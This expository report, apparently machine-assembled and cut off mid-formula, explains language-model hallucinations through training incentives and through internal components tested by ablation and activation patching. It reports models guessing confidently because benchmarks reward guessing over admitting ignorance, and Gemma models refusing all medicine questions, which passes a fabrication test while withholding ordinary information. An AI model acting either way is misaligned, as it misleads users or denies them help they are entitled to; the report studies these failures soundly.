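# Explaining language model failures from training and from internal components, and testing the link by intervention

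## Two kinds of explanation for the same failure

Large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, sometimes state plausible but false or unsupported claims as fact, which researchers call hallucinations. Researchers explain hallucinations, like other failures, in two ways. Behavioural explanations are based on the text the model learned from, what its training rewarded, and the pattern of its inputs and outputs. Component-level explanations identify the parts of the network whose activity produced the answer. Research on the two kinds of explanation has mostly proceeded separately. Researchers connect them by changing either the training or a part of the trained model, then checking whether the failure changes too.

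*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes the question "Who manufactures the medicine volor pri octacap?" No such medicine exists. A model might still name a pharmaceutical company, in the same tone it would use if asked about aspirin. Researchers like such questions because they can tell that the answer is invented without checking any sources.

The question follows a method from *HalluLens*, a hallucination benchmark by Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025). They mixed words from different names in a list of about 250,000 real drugs, then checked that none of the resulting names was on the list. They did the same for animals, plants and bacteria. GPT-4o treated 65.89% of all the invented names as real, compared with 11.48% for Llama 3.1 405B.

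Those models date from 2024, but newer ones fail in the same way. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested models from as late as 2025 on more than 60,000 invented terms and names. Six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters supplied information in 33.4% of cases when asked what the invented item meant, and in 16.2% when asked whether it existed. For invented technical terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 35.00% on questions about meaning and 2.83% on questions about existence, though it showed no such gap for invented events and titles. Asking who manufactures a medicine assumes that the medicine exists, so the octacap question is of the riskier kind. Jung and Gonen also observed that assistants that search the web first often decline to answer, probably because an empty search result indicates that the item doesn't exist.

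There are two explanations for why the model named a company, and each can seem complete on its own. The first is that training rewarded plausible continuations, and a company name usually follows a question of this form. Training also rewarded guessing over admitting ignorance. The second is that certain components were active on this input and together made a company name the most probable next word.

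### What is inside a language model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. During pre-training it sees an enormous amount of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so as to lower

$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token that really came next and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. Truth appears nowhere in the formula. If the training text makes a false continuation as likely as a true one, the two cost the same.

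Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text. Given the octacap question, it may answer, or it may write four more questions in the style of a pharmacy exam. Developers then train it further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers. In this report, "instruction tuning" means this whole second phase, which produces the instruction-tuned model that people chat with. A behavioural explanation can point to either phase, and the two phases reward different things.

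Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token position, and updates it layer by layer. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward network, which read from the stream and add their results back into it. Attention heads move information between positions, for instance from the words "volor pri octacap" to the place where the answer begins. The feed-forward network works on one position at a time. In the models that Gao and colleagues studied it computes

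$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x, \qquad h = W_{\text{down}}\,z.$$

Here $x$ is the incoming vector, the $W$s are weight matrices, $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Each entry $z_j$ is the activation of one neuron. That neuron writes in a fixed direction $w_j$, which is column $j$ of $W_{\text{down}}$, so the layer's output is the sum $h = \sum_j z_j w_j$. We can therefore calculate what a single neuron added and what the layer would have produced with that neuron's activation halved. The effect on later layers is harder to predict because they do not respond in proportion to the change.

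Single neurons are often poor units of explanation, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers prefer features, which are directions in the space of activations that tend to be active for one recognisable kind of content. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) give the Golden Gate Bridge as an example in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, and note that features do not correspond one to one with neurons. A common way to find features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers think performs one task.

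A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. A probe trained on activations from correct and invented answers estimates the probability that a new answer is invented. Accurate predictions show that the activations contain information about whether an answer is invented, but the model may not use that information.

### Marr's three levels

Cognitive scientists faced a similar problem long before language models, and many of them use a scheme by the neuroscientist David Marr. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. The table uses Marr's cash register example, as given by He and colleagues.

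| Level | Question | Cash register | Language model, after Ku and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and what would the ideal solution be? | Addition | The training objective, and departures from an ideal solution |
| Algorithmic | By what representations and steps does it approximate that solution? | Decimal digits, added from the right, with carrying | Representations and processes inferred from errors, similarity judgements and associations |
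| Implementation | What physically carries out the steps? | Gears or silicon | Neurons, circuits and patterns of activity |

Ku and colleagues have good reason to begin at the top level. People wrote the training objective, so it is known even though almost everything else about a language model is obscure, and one can reason from it to the model's unknown behaviour. This reasoning has predicted real errors, such as GPT-4's trouble with counting tasks whose correct answer is an uncommon number. Behavioural explanations belong at this level. Component-level explanations start from the implementation and reach the algorithmic level when researchers assign a meaning to a feature or circuit, such as "this one is active for familiar drug names". He and colleagues add that the levels constrain one another, since a clear account of the task narrows the search for algorithms and knowledge of the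 parts rules out algorithms that those parts could not run.

The scheme has trouble accounting for history because Marr's computational level describes a task and leaves out the events that shaped the system performing it. Suppose two models have the same architecture and the same next-token objective, but only one saw a complete register of licensed drugs during pre-training. They are the same system at the computational level, yet they may well differ on volor pri octacap, and the cause would be that difference in training data. Ku and colleagues bring in some history by comparing training to evolution, where pressures shape an organism as the objective shapes a model. But a pressure only gives the direction in which a system tends to move. Instruction tuning also leaves the model with at least two objectives, so it is no longer obvious whether the model is continuing a text or satisfying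 a customer when it names the company.

Researchers also apply the levels to different things. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), earlier work such as Hamrick and Mohamed's *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) applied them to the learning process. For a system that learns by trial and error from rewards, the "algorithm" was the learning algorithm, and the "implementation" included the choice of architecture and optimiser. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* applies the levels to the trained model instead, where the algorithm is the steps that lead from the question to the company name. Both uses are legitimate, but anyone who confuses them will mistake a fact about training for a fact about the mechanism. Ku and colleagues also acknowledge that the line between algorithm and implementation is unclear in a neural network.

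### Ultimate and proximate causes

Biologists distinguish proximate explanations from ultimate ones, which include history. In 1961 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler on his porch in New Hampshire had set off south on the night of August 25th. The proximate explanation is the shortening days, the weather and the bird's physiology. According to *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, the ultimate explanation is that the warbler's ancestors inherited the same habit and reproduced successfully. This explanation adds a remote causal mechanism in the bird's ancestry and doesn't require a purpose.

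Active neurons are the proximate cause of the company name, and training is the remote cause. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, has argued for a similar distinction in her own field. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, she describes most interpretability work, including experiments that intervene on the model, as "instance-level", meaning that it studies a fully trained model on a given input. She told Quanta Magazine (2025) that without understanding a model's origins, one does not understand why anything in it works. That is a strong claim, and some in the field define it in a way that excludes origins. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the discipline partly by its concern with the network in isolation.

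Biologists themselves dispute the terms borrowed from Mayr. According to *Review of From Darwin to Derrida by David Haig*, Haig argues that the debate conflates two distinctions, one between immediate and historical causes and the other between mechanism and function. "How did it come to be so?" and "What is it for?" can have different answers. In *More on how and why*, replying to commentaries on their work, Kevin Laland and his colleagues point out that even the two commentators who defended "ultimate causation" disagreed about what it was.

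Marr's scheme has the same trouble with training. The next-token objective resembles a function, while the particular corpus, the order of the data and the later tuning are history. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) separates the two in Aristotle's terms, with the optimisation process as a network's efficient cause and the task it solves as its final cause. A behavioural explanation usually mixes the two, so it helps to ask which one the explanation relies on. For example, "the objective rewards guessing" would hold for any model with that objective, while "the corpus contained no list of real drugs" is a fact about this model's training.

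The analogy also fails because training is much more like the development of one individual than the evolution of a lineage. A single set of weights changes step by step, and nothing reproduces. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, sets out the ethologist Niko Tinbergen's expanded list: mechanism, ontogeny (the development of the individual), phylogeny and adaptive significance. Ontogeny is a proximate question on that list, so calling training the "ultimate" cause of a hallucination makes it sound more remote than it is. Researchers can save copies of a model during training and examine its components as they form, which they can't do with a warbler's ancestors.

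### Why the two answers need not compete

Training can affect an answer only through the weights it leaves behind. Once those are fixed, the history adds nothing:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{weights}, \text{input}, \text{history}) = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{weights}, \text{input}).$$

Training shapes the weights, the weights and input determine component activity, and that activity produces the company name. Statisticians call this kind of causal chain mediation. If a behavioural explanation is true, some mechanism in the model's components must make it true, and every component in that mechanism has a training history. But the mechanism might involve millions of neurons and have no short description, and the handful of neurons a researcher has singled out may not be the ones through which the training pressure acts.

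*Rethinking Causation in Cancer with Evolutionary Developmental Biology* contrasts studies of molecular markers, which examine how a cancer arises in a patient, with evolutionary studies, which examine why cancers occur at all. It concludes that both are necessary but that even together they are insufficient. Something similar may hold for models. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that research on mechanisms has mostly described what trained networks contain and has done less to explain how and why those contents form.

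The two explanations can still conflict, for example by predicting different failures. Suppose the behavioural explanation is that the model guesses about obscure drugs because its training text says little about them. Jung and Gonen found some support for this. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, how often models declined to answer about invented concepts correlated much more strongly with how often they declined about rare real concepts (0.755) than about common ones (0.322). Gao and colleagues interpret the neurons they found as carrying "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request even when that means saying something false. If they are right, a drug being well known should do little to prevent the failure. If a user asked in which year aspirin's manufacturer moved to the Moon, the same neurons should push the model towards naming a year, whereas rarity alone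 gives no reason to expect a failure about such a familiar drug. Someone could extend the behavioural explanation by adding that instruction tuning rewarded compliance, but then we would have learned something about the training from the component finding.

The other conflict is over repairs. Under a behavioural explanation, the repair is further training with different data or with rewards that stop favouring guesses. Under a component-level explanation, it is to turn certain components down in the finished model. These repairs are rivals only when one explanation implies that the other's repair will not hold. If the chosen neurons are a few of many components that produce the same habit, turning them down may fix the model's answers to the test questions and little else. If the habit depends on components that tuning barely alters, more tuning may hide it without removing it. Gao and colleagues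 judge that scaling the neurons they chose up or down is too crude for effective control, since a repair also has to preserve the model's usefulness.

A repair can also pass the test for the wrong reason. Bang and colleagues found that Google's Gemma models gave no information about invented medicines because they gave none about any medicine. Such a model correctly declines to describe volor pri octacap but also fails to describe aspirin, so its score on invented drugs looks the same as that of a model that recognises unfamiliar names. Questions about real drugs would reveal the difference in behaviour, while the component-level task is to find what inside the model separates a general refusal from a check on the name.

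To connect the two levels, we need to know which training pressures build which components, and whether those components produce the failure. The order in which a model learns can be evidence. In *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, Saphra argues that we can be more confident that some language models represent sentences hierarchically because they learn local patterns early, and learn longer dependencies more easily when these can build on familiar short phrases. Such evidence is suggestive, so we also need to know how intervening on the training or on a component can test the connection. If the test succeeds, there is still the question of what it shows about the model's reliability on questions that nobody tried. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examined the neurons reported by Gao and colleagues. The neurons still predicted hallucinations,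 and suppressing them still changed the model's accuracy, but the evidence did not support the claim that those particular neurons were special.

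## Explanations from training data and objectives

Researchers can test a behavioural explanation without looking inside a model by working out from its training which questions it should get wrong, then asking them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression*. Both models had learned mainly by autoregression, predicting each word of internet text from the words before it. From this, the researchers predicted errors on tasks that have one right answer and involve no chance, such as decoding a simple cipher.

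### How common text distorts exact tasks

A model that continues text is looking for the most probable output given its input. By Bayes' rule, this is the output that maximises

$$P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\,P(\text{output}).$$

The left-hand factor measures how well an output fits the input, and $P(\text{output})$ measures how common the output is in text generally. In rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, only one sentence fits each coded message. The left-hand factor should therefore be zero for every other sentence, and it shouldn't matter how common the right one is. But a model learns the cipher from examples, and its estimates are imperfect, so several sentences get nonzero values and $P(\text{output})$ favors the more common ones.

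One coded message contained the phrase "their names were chanted", which GPT-4 decoded as "their names were changed". The greater frequency of "changed" could explain this error. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gave the coded text a probability of 0.9 if the word was "chanted" and 0.05 if it was "changed", but "changed" was 100 times more common in such a sentence. "Changed" would then be more probable by $0.05 \times 100$ to $0.9$, or more than five to one, even though "chanted" fits the code far better.

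It follows that accuracy should fall when the right answer is unlikely text, or when the task is rare in the training text and the model has had fewer examples to learn it from. McCoy and colleagues expected unlikely inputs to lower accuracy less often, mainly when the answer depends on having seen that exact input before. To test unlikely answers, they took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with improbable ones, and then shuffled the words to get the least likely set. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on some of the tasks.

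| Task | Likely or common case | Unlikely or rare case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Ordinary sentence: 51% | Shuffled words: 13% |
| Put reversed words back in order | Ordinary sentence: 97% | Shuffled words: 53% |
| Swap each article with the word before it | Ordinary sentence: 83% | Shuffled words: 2% |
| Sort a list of words | Alphabetical: 80% | Reverse alphabetical: 32% |
| Apply a formula to a number | $(9/5)x + 32$, Celsius to Fahrenheit: 33% | $(7/5)x + 31$: 0% |
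| Give a public figure's birthday | Often mentioned online: 99% | Seldom mentioned online: 23% |

Counting showed the same pattern. GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters but also answered 30 when there were 29, and 30 is much more common in text. Larger numbers are also harder to count to, but McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy at counting characters correlated more strongly with how common the number was (0.88) than with its size (0.76).

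The sorting task had the best control, because it tested whether reverse order is harder regardless of what the training text contains. In a large web corpus, "alphabetical order" appears about 150 times as often as "reverse alphabetical order", whereas "ascending" and "descending" order are about equally common. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions, at 82% and 80%, so reversing an order isn't hard in itself.

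Of these tasks, asking for a birthday is the most like asking about our invented medicine, volor pri octacap, because nobody can work out a birthday from a name. Given a message in a rare cipher that shifts each letter by 10, GPT-4 once replied with the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". A model that has barely learned a cipher can extract almost no information from the input, so its answer comes almost entirely from what is common in text. The same reasoning applies to volor pri octacap if the training text contains nothing about the name.

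McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model behaves as if it calculated the two factors in Bayes' rule, not that it actually does so. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), extended the tests to five models and all 25 possible shifts. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on the three most common shifts and under 3% on every other. Like GPT-4, Claude 3 did best on a shift of 13, but it also decoded some rare shifts well, so it had probably learned a more general method despite similar training pressure.

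The journal version also concedes that next-word prediction may not be the specific cause. Any system that models text would probably favour likely word sequences, and any system that learns from statistics would probably do better on common tasks. The experiments varied the questions but not the training, so they cannot separate next-word prediction from these broader causes.

### Reasoning models

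Those accuracy figures are now out of date. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to work through problems in a hidden chain of reasoning before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version. On the cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It was far more accurate than GPT-4 throughout, but the gap between likely and unlikely sentences had not narrowed.

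The effect of rare tasks had shrunk much more. On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions, but its scores were so high that any difference would have been hard to see. McCoy and colleagues therefore made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", and o1 again did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but used far more reasoning tokens on the second-letter version.

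The results suggest that reasoning training made o1 fail less often without much changing which sentences were hard for it. OpenAI has not published the details of o1's training, so McCoy and colleagues inferred that it included a long phase of next-word prediction. They suggest that common text could affect o1 either as it writes its chain of reasoning or as it chooses between possible chains, but accuracy scores and token counts can't show which of these happens.

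### From judging statements to generating them

The cipher experiments show a tendency, but they don't give a rate at which a model should invent facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) derives one from calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. The paper extends this idea to the pieces of information in generated text, using arbitrary facts such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. People will keep writing about lunches that are not in the training data, so a model that predicts text well must give such statements some probability. It can't tell the true ones from the false ones, and far more of them are false. The model will therefore make up false statements about lunches, even if everything in its training data was true.

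Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) generalised this result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They compared generating statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. If a model's probabilities are a poor guide to which statements are valid, the model must also generate many invalid ones.

Suppose that every plausible statement belongs either to a valid set $V$ or to a set of errors $E$, and that the training text contains only valid statements. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a statement $x$ in the training distribution and $\hat{p}(x)$ its probability under the base model. The model's error rate is $\text{err} = \hat{p}(E)$, the total probability it assigns to errors.

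We can build a test in which half the statements come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random from $E$. The model can be used to classify them if we accept a statement whenever $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|E|$ and reject it otherwise. The share of statements misclassified is $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, where "iiv" stands for "Is it valid?".

Wrong verdicts come in two kinds, and both have a limit.

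- **Accepted errors.** Each has a probability above $1/|E|$ under the model. The share of $E$ that the judge accepts therefore cannot exceed the probability that the model generates one of these errors.
- **Rejected valid statements.** Let $A$ be the set of accepted statements and let $\delta = |\hat{p}(A) - p(A)|$. The share of training text that the judge rejects is at most $\delta$ more than the probability that the model generates a rejected statement. That probability includes the rejected errors, plus at most $|V|$ valid statements with a probability of at most $1/|E|$ each.

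Each kind makes up half of the test, so their sum is $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. Together the accepted and rejected errors account for the whole of $\text{err}$, which gives

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

When the model is answering questions, Kalai and colleagues replace $|V|/|E|$ with the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so this term is about 0.005. If the judge got 20% of its verdicts wrong and $\delta$ were zero, the model would give wrong birthdays at least 39% of the time.

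The term $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration, and pre-training tends to make it small. If $\delta$ is not zero, the model could lower its training loss by multiplying the probability of every accepted statement by the same factor, for some factor close to 1, and rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1. Training has therefore not reached a minimum. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning.

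Hallucination is not inevitable for every system. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it answers only what it can from a fixed database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. But the program is a poor model of human text, so its $\delta$ is large.

The inequality connects a model's errors to the quality of its judgements but explains neither, so we still need a reason why the judging is hard. Kalai and colleagues offer several. The facts may follow no pattern, the model may be unable to represent the pattern, the problem may be too hard to compute, the question may be unlike anything in training, or the training text may itself be wrong.

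Researchers have explained letter-counting errors in different ways. DeepSeek-V3 gave 2 or 3 as the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one. Kalai and colleagues attribute the error to a poor model, partly because models receive words as tokens several letters long. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words, and they linked its counting errors to how common the right number was. The tasks differ, and both causes may be real. Both accounts are based on the models' behaviour, and we would need to know how a given model counts to choose between them.

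### Facts that appear once in training

When facts follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues can replace the judge's error rate with a quantity counted from the training data, the share of examples whose question appears only once. This share estimates how often the model will meet questions whose answers it has never seen. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%.

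Call this share $\text{sr}$, the singleton rate, leaving out examples in which the answer is "I don't know". With $N$ training examples and at least $|E_c|$ wrong answers to every question, the error rate satisfies, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

If 20% of birthday examples are singletons, a calibrated base model should get roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. The corrections matter for small datasets. With 100 million examples and $\delta = 0$, the guaranteed error rate is about 18%, but with 10,000 examples the term in $N$ is about 0.9, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate close to the singleton rate, so the bound cannot be much higher.

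Singletons, the facts a model saw only once in training, help to estimate how much it never saw. They do not show that the model fails on those particular facts. Kalai and Vempala noted that references to published articles usually appear many times in training text. Their argument therefore does not explain invented references, which must have another cause, such as a model's limited capacity.

The theorem assumes that all training text is true, that training questions come from the same distribution as later ones, and that each fact has only one wording. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. The theorem also assumes that answers are random and independent across questions. If that assumption fails, a model could make fewer errors than the theorem requires. For example, if the names of medicines indicated their makers, a model could learn the pattern and use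 it to answer questions about them.

The theorem doesn't quite cover the octacap question, because it assumes that every question has a correct answer besides "I don't know", and a medicine that doesn't exist has no manufacturer. It applies to questions about obscure medicines that do exist. Kalai and Vempala treat fabricated prompts as a separate cause of hallucination. Their example is a text that begins by introducing the names of "The 15 Elves of San Salami". A model is unlikely to continue such a text by saying that the names are unknown if its training text contains no such retractions.

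### Why later training may not stop the guessing

Developers could use instruction tuning to teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the benchmarks used to judge models discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers this way, and the tenth gave partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

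Suppose a model is 60% confident in its answer. If errors cost nothing, a guess is worth 0.6 points on average and abstaining is worth 0. If an error costs 3 points, the guess is worth

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6,$$

and the model should abstain. In general, if an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points, guessing pays only when the model's confidence is above $t$. A cost of 3 corresponds to a threshold of 75% (Kalai and colleagues print a cost of 2, but their formula gives 3). They propose stating the threshold in the instructions of existing benchmarks, because a few extra hallucination tests would carry little weight against the many that reward guessing.

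The arithmetic is sound, but its link to a model's behaviour is less certain. A benchmark score doesn't change any weights, so the scoring rule affects a model only if developers train with a similar rule or choose between versions by their scores. A survey of benchmarks can't show how much they do either. The octacap question requires a further step, because naming a company for an invented medicine can never earn a point. The model must have picked up the habit on questions about real things and carried it over. Gao and colleagues present the neurons they found as support for this account, but the most direct test would be to train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

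Kalai and colleagues argue that letting assistants look things up does not remove the incentive to guess, because a scoring rule that ignores errors still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing. However, Jung and Gonen observed that assistants often decline to answer after an empty search, so this incentive does not always lead them to guess.

### When the model can answer the separate questions

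The singleton argument is about facts that a model had no chance to learn. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* whether models also fail when they have the facts. In their account, a cue in the question activates a common association that overrides the detail that matters. For example, when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models advise walking because short distances usually go with walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

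Let $y_s$ be the shortcut answer and $y^*$ the right one. Let $\pi_s$ and $\pi^*$ be how often the cue and association behind each answer occur together in training text, and let $c_s$ and $c^*$ be how strongly each association leads to its answer. For a question $z$, Hu and colleagues derive approximately

$$\frac{P(y_s \mid z)}{P(y^* \mid z)} \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\pi_s}{\pi^*} \cdot \frac{c_s}{c^*}.$$

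If the shortcut is common enough in training, the model will prefer the wrong answer. But the derivation assumes that the rest of the question does not shift the balance between the two associations, which is close to assuming that the model ignores the decisive detail. Hu and colleagues present this as a simple case and add that the result still holds if the question shifts the balance only by a limited amount.

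The experiment is more informative than the theorem. Hu and colleagues took pairs of similar scientists from Wikipedia and wrote 2,925 descriptions. Each description fitted both scientists in a pair except for one added fact, which ruled one of them out. Models without web access had to choose between the two names. Hu and colleagues also asked the models about the deciding fact separately for each scientist, and in another version of the test they supplied both scientists' profiles.

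| Model | Reasoning effort | Errors with names only | Errors with profiles supplied | Share of names-only errors where both separate answers were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.90% | 0.17% | 60.66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.22% | 0.00% | 36.26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Non-reasoning | 37.23% | 3.38% | 55.10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Reasoning | 10.56% | 0.00% | 45.31% |
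| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Low | 2.50% | 0.00% | 78.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | High | 3.15% | 0.00% | 80.43% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.76% | 0.00% | 57.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.26% | 0.00% | 53.00% |

In six of the eight settings, the model had answered both separate questions correctly in more than half of the cases it got wrong. Cases where it had answered both incorrectly never made up more than 5.5% of a model's errors. Missing knowledge still made errors more likely. For example, Claude at low effort chose wrongly in 19% of cases when it had both facts right and in 40% when it didn't. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal, GPT-5.2 slightly, and Gemini not at all. Gemini helped to write the questions, so its low error rates may be misleading.

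A second test used 500 everyday choices like the car wash, and each question stated the decisive detail. DeepSeek chose wrongly in 36.4% of cases, Claude in 16.2%, GPT in 8.8% and Gemini in 3.6%.

Hu and colleagues also checwhether the models were choosing the more famous scientist, but all the models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was more famous. GPT-5.2 at high effort, for example, had an error rate of 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut must be a link between a scientist and a particular award, institution or field. That is plausible, but they had no access to the training text and could not count how often such links occur. Without those counts, almost any pattern of errors could be made to fit the frequency explanation.

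### What training leaves unexplained

Behavioural explanations predict error rates for groups of questions much better than they predict individual failures. GPT-4 gave the right birthday for 23% of the least-mentioned public figures, but the theory doesn't predict which ones. Hu and colleagues tested standard methods for detecting individual errors on the scientist questions, using the smaller model Llama 3.1 8B. Methods that read the model's activations reached an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Methods based on the model's uncertainty reached at most 0.58.

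The mechanism behind the error is also unresolved. A model might name a company for "volor pri octacap" because it has no internal check for whether the name is familiar, or because it has one but a tendency to answer overrides the result. Both explanations are consistent with training that rewards plausible text and guessing. Hu and colleagues say that their evidence is behavioural and that they did not observe the competition between associations that their theory describes.

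Most remedies based on these explanations require more training, with different data, a different objective or a different scoring rule. Hu and colleagues nearly eliminated errors without retraining by supplying the scientists' profiles, but only because they already knew which facts the model would need. To correct a finished model on unforeseen questions, a developer would have to know which of its components to change.

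## What an intervention on a component measures

Suppose an attention head is active on most questions where a model makes up a drug's manufacturer, and inactive on most it answers correctly. The head may be causing the made-up answers. Alternatively, an earlier layer might detect that the drug's name is unfamiliar, and this signal could both activate the head and separately lead the model to guess. In that case, the head's activity would predict made-up answers without causing any of them.

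Researchers separate these cases with the do-operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. Let $h$ be the head's activity and $y$ the model's answer. Then $p(y \mid h = 0)$ is the distribution of answers in runs where the head is inactive without intervention, and $p(y \mid \text{do}(h := 0))$ is the distribution when the researcher sets the head's activity to zero, whatever the model would have computed.

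Suppose the model gets 200 questions about drugs that don't exist. The head is active on 100 of them, and the model invents a manufacturer for 80 of those and 20 of the other 100. The model invents a manufacturer 20% of the time when the head happens to be inactive. If the researcher switches the head off for all 200 questions and the model still invents 100 manufacturers, the rate under $\text{do}(h := 0)$ is 50%. That was the overall rate before the intervention, so switching the head off did not lower it.

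Probes find patterns in a model's activations but don't show whether its output depends on them. According to *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), the same is true of sparse autoencoders, so a researcher has to change a feature to learn whether the output depends on it.

Language models are unusually convenient subjects for such experiments. A doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it, so trials compare different patients. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that a researcher can run one model on the same input with and without the intervention and compare the results directly. The weights and all activity before the chosen component stay the same. The model recomputes everything after that component, so the measured effect includes any reaction in later layers.

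### Choosing the new activity

An intervention has to put something in place of the component's normal activity $z$. The choice determines what the experiment measures.

| Intervention | New activity | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | Nothing of the component's contribution |
| Mean ablation | The average of $z$ over a dataset | What the component contributes on average |
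| Resample ablation | The value of $z$ on another input | A value that the model really produces |
| Activation patching from a matched input | The value of $z$ on an input that differs in one respect | Whatever the two inputs have in common |
| Scaling | $\alpha z$ | The component's pattern across inputs, at a different strength |
| Steering | $h + \alpha v$, for activations $h$ and a chosen direction $v$ | The existing activity, with a fixed amount added |

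Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on the octacap question, 4 on the same question about aspirin, and 5 on average. Zero ablation changes the activation by 6 units, mean ablation by 1, and patching from the aspirin question by 2. If only zero ablation changes the answer, the cause may be the loss of the 5 units that the neuron contributes to almost every input, and we would learn little about invented medicines.

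Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, similarly argue that replacing an activation with its average is slightly more principled than replacing it with zero, because zero has no special meaning in the model. But Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, report an argument that both replacements take a model too far from the activations it could actually have. Using values from real inputs reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a value that is normal on one input may not fit the model's other activations on a different input.

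Patching from a matched input lets the researcher choose what to vary. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Copying activity from a run on "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark, while copying from an Italian version of the prompt locates those that handle the language.

For the octacap question, a researcher could copy activity from "Who manufactures the medicine aspirin?" to find the components that respond to the drug's name. But both questions call for a company name, so a component that prepares the model to give one may be equally active in both runs. Copying its activity from one run to the other would then have no effect, even if the model could not have invented a manufacturer without it. To find that component, the researcher would need a second comparison, perhaps with a question about whether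 the medicine exists.

Scaling and steering need no second input, which makes them practical for controlling a finished model, but they are harder to interpret as explanations. If adding a direction $v$ makes a model admit ignorance more often, this shows that $v$ can control that behaviour. The model may still use a different mechanism when it admits ignorance without the intervention, and $v$ may combine several concepts.

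### Direct and indirect effects

Vig and colleagues introduced a way to measure how much of an input's effect passes through a given component. They took it from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians use to separate direct from indirect effects. For example, a drug may cause headaches that patients treat with aspirin, which also affects their recovery. The drug then has one effect on recovery through the aspirin and another that bypasses it.

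Let $x$ and $x'$ be two inputs and let $z(x)$ be the component's activity on $x$. Let $y(x, z)$ be the outcome when the model runs on $x$ with the component set to $z$. In the form that subtracts one outcome from another, the total effect, the natural direct effect and the natural indirect effect are

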